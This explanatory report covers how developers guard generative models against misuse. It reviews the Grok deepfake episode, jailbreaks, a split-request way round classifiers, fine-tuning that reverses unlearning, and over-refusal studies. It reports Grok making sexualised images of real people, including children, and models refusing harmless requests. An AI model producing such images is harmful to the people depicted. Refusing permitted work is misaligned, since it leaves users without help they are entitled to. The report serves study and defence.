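# Are Misuse Fixes in Generative Models Easy? Refusal Training, Capability Removal and Their Side Effects

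## What does it mean to stop a generative model from being misused?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from a large collection of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models that write text, while image generators such as Midjourney turn a written description into a picture. Most people use these tools for ordinary work, but some deliberately use them to cause harm, which is called misuse. The term doesn't cover a model's own errors, such as a wrong drug dose, or anything a model does that nobody asked for.

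The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines for developers, lists the usual examples of misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, and nonconsensual intimate images of real people. The guidelines count only the risk that a model adds. If a search engine already returns the same instructions, a chatbot that repeats them adds little risk. Developers call their countermeasures safeguards, and *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system.

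### How developers build a model

Today's generative models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a programmer writes the instructions by hand. A programmer can remove a feature from ordinary software by deleting the code behind it. But a trained model is a file of numbers, so a developer who wants to remove its knowledge of nerve agents has no passage of text to find and delete.

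Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples. A text model learns to predict the next piece of a passage, while an image generator learns how pictures go with their captions. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge but no training in what to withhold, so it will continue a text about explosives much as it would a recipe.

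Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it to imitate worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores often come from human raters, who make mistakes and disagree with one another. The scores are therefore an imperfect guide to what the developer wants, and models trained this way sometimes flatter the user.

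The finished model then goes into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Some of the measures against misuse are in that surrounding software.

### Where a developer can step in

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to start an old car without the key. They may have lost the key to their own car, or they may be trying to steal someone else's. A developer who wants to keep thieves from getting an answer can intervene at five points, the earliest long before anyone asks the question.

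Data filtering removes material from the training data before the model learns from it. To keep a model from helping with car theft, for example, developers would remove guides to car theft and perhaps many repair manuals. Filtering usually targets more serious harms. Bengio and colleagues point to virology papers, which may make a text model more useful for dangerous biology, and to images of nudity, which can enable an image generator to produce fake intimate pictures.

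The developer can still alter the weights after training. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or ability, and concept erasure does the same to an image generator. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, as opposed to cancelling the influence of particular training examples.

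Refusal training changes the model's behaviour. The developer trains the model on examples of declined requests and rewards it for declining, but everything it learned about ignition wiring stays in its weights.

Filters and account rules are outside the model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe both in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, for a hypothetical developer whose defences resemble those they expect leading companies to use. A safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, checks every incoming request. If it classes the car question as harmful, it rejects the question and logs the incident. Otherwise the question goes to the refusal-trained model. Another classifier then checks the question and answer together, since a harmless-looking question can draw out a harmful answer.

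The last type of safeguard is the product's rules on who may do what. The same hypothetical developer verifies customers' identities, so that a banned user struggles to open a new account. If a user repeatedly makes suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends them, then warns them and then bans them. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. A developer can also reserve a powerful version of a model for trusted customers.

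A user can sometimes get past these measures by splitting up a request. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the user asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch on a car with a key cylinder, and in another which wires need to touch. A mechanic might ask either question, so a classifier that checks a single conversation has little evidence of misuse, but a record of the whole account might reveal the pattern. Developers therefore layer their safeguards, a practice they call defence in depth, hoping that a request that gets past one layer will fail at another. In *Second Key Update*, an earlier publication in the same series, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say that layering gives much stronger protection, but that attacks designed to break each layer in turn can still defeat several layers.

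### Cannot, will not, may not

Arguments about misuse often confuse three aims. Data filtering and unlearning are meant to limit capability, so that the model is unable to help, whoever asks and however they phrase the request. Refusal training is meant to change behaviour, so that the model declines requests it could help with. Account rules are meant to restrict access, so that the model helps only some users. Filters applied outside the model don't quite fit these categories, because they change how the product behaves without changing the model's capability or trained behaviour.

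All of this can look the same to a user. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that a refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate classifier that triggers an automated reply. The paper distinguishes a pre-mitigation model, which has no safety measures and refuses nothing, from the post-mitigation model that customers normally use. Tests on the first show what the model can do, and tests on the second show how much of that the safeguards block. If a company publishes only the post-mitigation results, outsiders cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

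Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of two products that differ in behaviour and access but hardly at all in capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released both on 9 June 2026 from the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic writes that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", but attributes this to the safeguards. The skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is in the weights that both products share.

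The difference matters most when a safeguard fails. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and a broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would give the user access to the skill those safeguards block. The same jailbreak would produce nothing useful from a model that truly lacked the skill. The difference is even greater for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users run these models on their own machines, where the developer cannot enforce filters or account rules, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

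### Two kinds of error

Any safeguard that sorts requests into harmful and harmless will sort some of them wrongly. Blocking a harmless request is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a false negative. Making a safeguard stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and only a better safeguard reduces both. Because harmful requests are rare, even a safeguard with a low false positive rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

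The developer has to choose a point on that scale. Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block a band of requests that it knew were probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch, knowing that the extra blocks would frustrate users. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the product now notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a user whose request was wrongly flagged may still get an answer.

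### What would make a fix easy

Someone who calls a fix easy might mean that the developer can make it quickly, that it stops people determined to misuse the model, that legitimate users will barely notice it, or that it lasts. A fix can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the others.

How quickly a developer can fix misuse depends a great deal on where it acts. Removing something from an existing model's training data means pretraining again, which takes weeks or months for a leading model. Classifiers are much quicker to change. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues retrains its classifiers and its assistant every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Anthropic took longer in a real case in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export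 controls that led Anthropic to suspend both products. By 30 June Anthropic had a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That is fast by most standards, but it fixes one technique. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the technique had exposed little that was new.

How much harm a fix prevents depends on how hard people try to get around it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes safeguards as often brittle, since models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once someone reframes the request or adds text to it. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to measure the effort this takes. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team (people the developer pays to attack its defences) tries to get them answered. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help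 as the unprotected model gives, and then plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Red-teamers who would have lost their accounts keep working with a time penalty, so the curve also reflects the effect of bans.

The developer next compares those hours with the time a would-be attacker of modest means is likely to spend. On this view, a breakable safeguard is good enough if it makes misuse take more time than most such people will spend. The comparison relies on expert guesses about attackers' patience, which is probably its weakest part, but it distinguishes a safeguard that fails in ten minutes from one that fails in ten weeks. Many published figures are cruder. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, from developers' own tests, that attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards about half the time, though the rate had been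 falling.

A defence's effect on legitimate users needs its own measurement, because a model that refused everything would stop every attack and be useless. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) warns that defences which look strong often get their results through blanket refusals. The paper tests interventions that steer a model while it runs, and checks them on two sets of harmless requests. One type of adapter raised refusals of those requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, about as much as steering the model directly towards refusal did. In separate tests of ability, scores in general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but success rates in coding and in the use of software tools fell. A defence can therefore harm users both through over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and through worse answers to the requests the model accepts. The new classifier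 in Anthropic's quick repair also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though the company gives no figure for the increase.

A fix may also not last. Attackers keep devising new jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. The UK AI Security Institute therefore treats upkeep as a separate class of safeguard, which it calls "maintenance safeguards". A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep patching it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, and its users can retrain the model as they please. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning, a short round of further training, reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. If so little training restores an ability, the unlearning had probably changed only the model's behaviour and left the capability in place. Data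 filtering may not last either, though it should hold up better than unlearning because the model never learns the material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

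## Who says harmful outputs are easy to fix, and what did the Grok case show?

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok, and several critics argued that the two companies could easily have prevented the pictures. The companies then tried several fixes within a few weeks, and journalists and regulators checked the results, so there is better evidence about this claim than about most claims that harmful outputs are easy to fix.

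### How many pictures, and how anyone knows

People can use Grok by tagging @Grok, a public account that answers in threads on X, through a chatbot inside X, or through a separate app and website. Everyone who can see a thread can see @Grok's answers in it, but pictures made in the chatbot or the app stay private unless the user shares them.

The fullest history of the feature is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. xAI let the public account generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July it introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which kept faces closer to the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Common Sense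 Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for families, dates the account's sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) to the summer of 2025, months before the button was added.

The Grok case was new in its scale. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, uses data from a company that collects posts on X. It reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then on, the account posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many.

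Conger and colleagues estimated how many of the images were sexual by running two AI models over 525,000 of them. One model identified pictures of women, the other classified those pictures as sexual or not, and people checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed about 65% as sexualised, which scales up to just over three million. Its count included men and children and treated swimwear as sexual, which probably explains much of the gap.

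The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate rests on few cases, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. Neither method could establish whether the person in a picture had consented, so both totals must include some pictures that wronged nobody. The totals would still be extraordinarily large if many pictures were excluded for that reason. For comparison, Conger and colleagues point out that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

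### The case that it was easy to stop

Alex Georges made the most specific version of the claim that harmful outputs are easy to fix. He runs AetherLab, a company that helps other firms put safeguards around their AI products. In a January 2026 Ars Technica article, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, Ashley Belanger reported his view that "easy tweaks" (Belanger's words) would let xAI block harmful outputs, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

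Georges first objected to Grok's published instructions, which forbade helping anyone who clearly intended to make CSAM but also told the model to assume good intent when users asked for pictures of young women. He argued that a chatbot can't apply a rule about clear intent, because users can leave their purpose unstated. He would rewrite the instructions and add a check on every request, which would block the obviously malicious ones and flag the doubtful ones. A second check would examine the finished picture, because even an innocent request can produce a sexualised image if the model's training pictures linked the subject of the request with sexualised content. Removing such pictures before training is a different remedy with its own drawbacks. He would also have several separate models run these checks, since the image generator's learned biases are part of the problem.

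Many developers already use this layered arrangement. AetherLab sells this kind of testing, though, and Georges acknowledged that he was making assumptions about how xAI's safeguards worked. Belanger's article suggested that xAI was leaving Grok to police itself, but xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that it had classifiers filtering both requests and outputs before the episode began. Some looked for particular words, such as "child". xAI also compared images with lists of known CSAM, a method that can match copies of those images but not new ones that Grok generates.

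If xAI's account is right, it was already using a version of what Georges recommended while Grok produced millions of sexualised images. That weakens the idea that adding filters is enough, but better filters might still have worked, and xAI might have been able to get them for a modest price.

The commissioner took roughly that view, concluding that with forethought the companies could have built a less harmful editing tool "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits", and that robust safeguards before launch would probably have prevented the sexualised deepfakes. This is the most authoritative claim that such fixes are easy, but it is a legal finding. Under Canadian law, the test is whether an organisation had a less intrusive way to achieve the same end, and the commissioner applied it by looking at what the companies had failed to assess. xAI, for instance, had rated the occasional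 generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and had not considered that large numbers of users might try it at once. The findings contain no estimate of what better safeguards would have cost or how many requests they would have wrongly refused.

Other critics focus more on companies' willingness to prevent harm than on the engineering. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X had also filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, but none of them included Grok's risks.

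Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy fellow at Stanford, contrasted xAI's swift intervention when Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in the summer of 2025 with its response to the photo editing, which it left largely alone for the first two weeks. The contrast is better evidence of xAI's priorities than of how difficult the work was, because stopping a chatbot from praising itself under one name is a much narrower task than recognising every sexualised edit of a stranger's photograph.

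### Pfefferkorn's "one easy solution"

Pfefferkorn (2026) made that comparison in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. The solution she proposes is a change in the law. She does not argue that a few adjustments to Grok would be enough, although the essay's title makes her seem to agree with Georges.

Pfefferkorn argues that for most harms, a company can freely red-team its own model, attacking it to find gaps and then closing them. For CSAM, a successful attack produces an illegal image, and the tester may have committed a crime by making or possessing it. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she writes that current American law neither protects well-meaning testers adequately nor distinguishes them properly from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from the work. She wants Congress to pass a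 safe harbour, a rule that shields responsible testers from prosecution. Newser's summary of her essay, *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026), reports her precedent that the US Justice Department extended similar protection to good-faith cybersecurity researchers in 2022, after years of delay and several major hacks.

In November 2025, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, ministers announced an amendment that would let "authorised testers", including technology firms and child safety charities, check models before release. Like Pfefferkorn, the UK government argued that developers who cannot test cannot find out when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. Even with government support, the amendment took more than five months to become law, on 29 April 2026, as part of the UK government's *Crime and Policing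 Act 2026*. It lets ministers create a defence for authorised people, but only through further regulations.

The argument is sound for images of children, where engineers cannot remove the obstacle it identifies. It explains much less of what happened with Grok, because most of the pictures showed adults. A company can lawfully test whether its model will put a clothed adult into a bikini, provided the people in the photographs have agreed. Reuters journalists ran such a test a few weeks later, using pictures of themselves. A safe harbour helps only developers who want to test. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, accepts Pfefferkorn's case for reform but doubts that xAI much wants a safer model, given that it has marketed Grok as "unfiltered".

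### Two weeks of fixes

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December and started a crisis protocol that day, searching for offending posts and acting against the users behind them. Their first official public response came on 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X blamed the people who had asked for the images and warned them of suspension and legal consequences, but announced no change to Grok.

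The first technical changes came on 8 January, eleven days after the companies say they became aware of the problem. xAI stopped the public account from generating images for anyone without a paid subscription. According to the companies, it also blocked that account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. Of the two changes, users noticed the paid limit, which sharply cut the number of images. But the limit also blocked harmless requests from non-subscribers, and it did nothing to stop harmful requests from subscribers. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that it was "a blunt instrument" and that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution". Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that people could still make images in the separate app without a subscription.

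The companies said that on 14 January xAI extended the block on sexualised deepfakes to the chatbot inside X and to the app and website, including for paying users. X announced that no one could use the public account to put real people into revealing clothes any longer. It also announced further restrictions in places where such content is illegal, but did not name them.

Restrictions by country depend on where the user is, but the person in the photograph may live somewhere else. The Dutch nonprofit Offlimits (2026) relied on this gap when it won a court order against Grok in March. The order protects people who live in the Netherlands. Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live, so Offlimits argues that xAI can obey only by withdrawing the function everywhere.

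The commissioner called xAI's eleven-day response "insufficient and untimely". Anthropic took eighteen days to repair Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but it suspended the product in the meantime, while xAI let the public account keep making pictures throughout.

### What testers found afterwards

On the public account the fixes worked fairly well. The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed about 20,000 of Grok's images from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reports that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. By 13 and 14 January, according to figures the Canadian commissioner cites, the share had fallen to nearly 10%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the second round of restrictions. Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that the account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in somewhat less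 revealing clothes.

The rest of Grok behaved differently. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results of a test by nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women. They gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and told it that the person in the picture had not consented.

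| Test | Prompts | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| Grok, 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, same or nearly the same prompts | not given | none |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first batch, the reporters had also warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the picture was meant to degrade the person. The lower rate in the second batch may reflect a repair, but with so few prompts the drop could easily be due to chance. Safeguards also don't account for all 24 failures. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew somebody else.

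These results appear to conflict with xAI's statement that the block covered every version of Grok from 14 January. The first batch overlapped with the rollout, but the second came two weeks later. Conger and colleagues also reported on 22 January that the new restrictions did not extend to the app or website. Either the block was missing in places or it was so weak that users didn't have to disguise what they wanted.

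The sample is small, and the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have refused those requests. It is still the most telling evidence in the affair. X and xAI had blamed "adversarial users" who deliberately got round the safeguards. Such users certainly existed, but the Reuters reporters weren't among them. They stated their bad intentions, which is the one situation where a model should refuse even if it has been told to assume good intent. Three rival products refused every time.

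In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that an investigation by the magazine Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. This shows a failure to remove pictures, but it doesn't by itself prove that Grok was still making them as freely. The same article reports that SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, had put its legal risks from Grok at more than 460 million euros. A larger safety team would have cost far less than that.

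### What regulators concluded

Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked access to Grok by 12 January, when Pfefferkorn published her essay. On 26 March an Amsterdam court banned Grok from undressing Dutch residents in pictures without their explicit permission, and it barred X from offering Grok while users could use it to make illegal content. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the penalty as 100,000 euros a day, up to 10 million. The judge accepted that X had done some work on the problem but found it unclear whether the changes were effective, The Record reported.

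The Canadian commissioner reached a similar conclusion in June. X had said in March that its measures cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but the commissioner replied that nobody could tell what total had halved. xAI supplied no figures on effectiveness for the separate app and said it had no reliable way to count the harmful deepfakes made there. By then it had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors. The commissioner welcomed this but found its effect unproven and left the complaint unresolved. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* explains that Canada's law gives the office little power to enforce such a finding.

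In Britain, Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom also found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. After X changed its systems, Ofcom dropped age checks from the formal investigation but continued to monitor them. This fix seems to have been simple, because X already knew which accounts it had verified and had to apply the rule consistently. On the harder question of illegal content, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported on 14 October that Ofcom had only just begun deciding whether X broke the law. The European Commission's investigation, open since 26 January, was still running in early December,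 when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

### What xAI chose, and what was hard

Much of the harm followed from decisions that the companies could have reversed quickly. They put an edit button on strangers' photographs and had Grok's public account post its results where the victim and everyone else could see them. xAI never assessed that account's risks separately because it saw the account as only another way to reach existing features, although public posting turned private pictures into harassment. The simplest and most reliable fix was to suspend Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked, as the Canadian commissioner recommended. The companies pointed to the safeguards they had added since January and replied that a suspension was not warranted.

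Consent is still hard to verify. A picture of someone in a swimsuit doesn't show whether that person agreed to it, and the commissioner conceded that checking may be impractical on a general-purpose platform. A developer can guess from the wording of the request or refuse all such edits. Guessing requires a classifier that accounts for context, which xAI was still developing and testing in June. Refusing is much easier, and rival products apparently did that.

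Reuters sent the rivals only requests that they ought to decline. Their perfect score shows that a developer can stop openly abusive edits, but the test didn't measure how often the same products turn away a swimwear shop or a person editing their own holiday photograph. It also didn't show how the rivals would hold up against a determined user, because the reporters didn't try to disguise their requests to those products. xAI's own later measures did block harmless requests. By June it had stopped everyone without a subscription from making pictures or videos in the main image section of its app, whatever they wanted to draw.

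## Why does training a model to refuse also make it refuse harmless requests?

Refusal training often causes over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, largely because the training examples don't show the model which part of a request made it harmful. The Reuters test of Grok's rivals didn't show how often those products do this. Researchers have studied over-refusal mostly in text models, where they can change a word or two in a question and see whether the model still answers.

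### How developers train a model to refuse

Refusal training starts with a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse any request that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so.

The developer then needs requests that break the policy. People can write these, or another model can generate them in bulk. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about elections. They generated about 40,000 manipulative requests by dividing politics into subtopics and specific aims, and varying the kind of person asking.

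Each request also needs an example answer. López-Ávila and colleagues instructed the model to refuse, so that it wrote its own refusals, and used a second model to check them. After one attempt, about 20% of the requests had no usable refusal. The usual method drops those requests, although they may be the hardest examples and so the most useful. Further attempts with stronger instructions reduced that share to 0.2%.

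In supervised training, the developer adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write down the quantity that this training minimises, called the loss:

$$L = \alpha \sum_{i} l(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} l(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

The first sum covers harmful requests ($x_h$) paired with refusals ($y_r$), and the second covers harmless requests ($x_b$) paired with helpful answers ($y_a$). The function $l$ is small when the model gives the example answer a high probability. The developer chooses $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to set how much the refusals count, and at $\alpha = 1$ the model trains only on refusals.

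Most developers then add preference training or reinforcement learning. In preference training, they supply two answers to the same request and make the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, an automatic check or another model can score the answers. Xue and colleagues' version also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those it gave before this stage.

### What the model learns from a filing cabinet

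One harmful request in Xue and colleagues' training data asks how to break into a locked office filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents. A harmless counterpart asks how to get documents out of an office filing cabinet legally and securely. The formula above doesn't identify theft as the reason to refuse the first request. Training makes a refusal more likely after the whole request, including "explain the steps" and "filing cabinet". Unless the model is also trained to answer harmless requests with similar wording, it can learn to treat those phrases as signs of danger.

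Xue and colleagues call these harmless phrases refusal triggers. To test the idea, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request while keeping everything else. An "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3 refused only 4% of the resulting harmless requests at first, but all of them after training on refusals alone. When training put most of the weight on harmless examples ($\alpha = 0.2$), it still refused 71%. When GPT-4o rewrote the harmless requests to resemble the originals less, refusals fell to 45%.

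The harmless examples in that experiment came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 of them, yet the trained model refused 96% of primary-school maths problems and 99% of a set of database questions. When they replaced those examples with just 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones, refusals fell to 1% in maths and 5% on the database questions. But the new model also refused fewer harmful requests. On one test it failed to refuse 8% of them, compared with 1% for the model trained with the general examples and 86% for the original model.

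The experiment is best read as a demonstration of the mechanism, because no company would release a chatbot that refuses nearly all arithmetic. Its refusal counts come from a search for stock phrases, which can misclassify answers. The repair took little effort and worked because the new examples resembled the harmful ones, but it was incomplete. The repaired model refused 59% of a set of especially difficult harmless prompts, up from 17% before training.

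The wording of the example refusals also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on answers that open with a stock refusal sentence made more false refusals than models trained only on the reasons for declining. A neutral stock opening that didn't mention safety also increased false refusals. Models seem to easily associate a fixed opening with superficial features of the request.

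Some of this pattern may predate refusal training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), an apologetic opening made a base model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, while an opening with "Okay" made it more selective about what it refused. Earlier text classifiers had a similar weakness. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites work from 2018 onwards that found them relying on surface cues.

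### How researchers measure over-refusal

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the first widely used test for this problem, *XSTest*, by hand. Its 250 harmless questions, of ten types, all have wording that could sound dangerous. One type uses words with two meanings, as in asking where to buy a can of coke. Others involve video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 harmful questions, which the researchers made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, becomes "kill a person". Without the harmful questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

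The 2023 results are dated, but they include an unusually easy fix. Llama 2 came with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, that emphasised safety. With this prompt, its largest chat version fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after Röttger and colleagues published early results and others also complained. Without it, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 16%, while the model still fully or partly refused all 200 harmful questions. Removing the prompt therefore eliminated about half of the over-refusal with no measured loss of safety, and the rest came from the model's weights.

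Röttger and colleagues attributed these failures to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. They also warned that a good score on XSTest proves little, since it contains only short, standalone questions in English. The test soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama 3 could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions.

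Cui and colleagues automated the process to build a much larger and harder test. A model with few safety restrictions first wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. It then rewrote each one as five prompts that were meant to be harmless but that a cautious model might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, which left 80,000 prompts judged harmless. In a check against expert labels, the voting let through 16% of the harmful prompts. But few of the rewritten prompts were harmful to begin with, so Cui and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of the final collection is harmful.

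They also selected about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of these, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, refused 44%. The largest Llama 2 refused 96%, while a Llama 3.1 model of the same size refused 3%. OpenAI cut GPT-3.5's refusals from 57% to 13% over three versions, but the last version refused only 62% of harmful prompts.

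These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because Cui and colleagues selected the hard prompts from those that models had refused. They note that a random sample of natural prompts produces very few refusals. Neither test estimates how often models wrongly refuse real users or how much those refusals matter. XSTest counts a refusal to discuss James Bond's social security number the same as a refusal to explain what suicide is.

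### The audit of 21 models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models in May 2026, using both tests and two collections of prompts about demographic groups. They collected more than 7 million responses and had two large models classify each as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. They then calculated each model's rate of over-refusal (the share of harmless prompts it refused) and of harmful compliance (the share of harmful prompts it gave an unsafe answer to).

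On OR-Bench, the reported over-refusal rates ran from 0.26% to 40.70%. (The paper's full results list 22 models, one of which refused just 0.04%.) These five models show how little one rate reveals about the other:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
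| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032, on a scale from −1 to 1). If models became safer simply by refusing more, the correlation would be strongly negative. In 2024, however, Cui and colleagues had found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

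The two studies measure slightly different things. Cui and colleagues counted how often a model refused harmful prompts, so answering one with safe advice lowered its score. Hasan and Biswas counted such answers as safe. They also tested different models and used the full set of harmless prompts rather than just the hard ones.

The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on one model, Airavata, an Indian model that refuses far more than any other in the audit and still gives many unsafe answers. Without it, the correlation calculated from the paper's full results is about −0.38, which is consistent with a trade-off but could be chance with so few models. Uncertain grading may also have hidden part of the relationship, because the two grading models agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356).

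The individual models are therefore better evidence than the correlation. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, and a related 32-billion-parameter model did better still, refusing 0.17% of harmless prompts and giving no unsafe answers. At least on this test, a model can refuse few harmless requests while complying with few harmful ones. The audit covers only English prompts and mostly small models, and it leaves out the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

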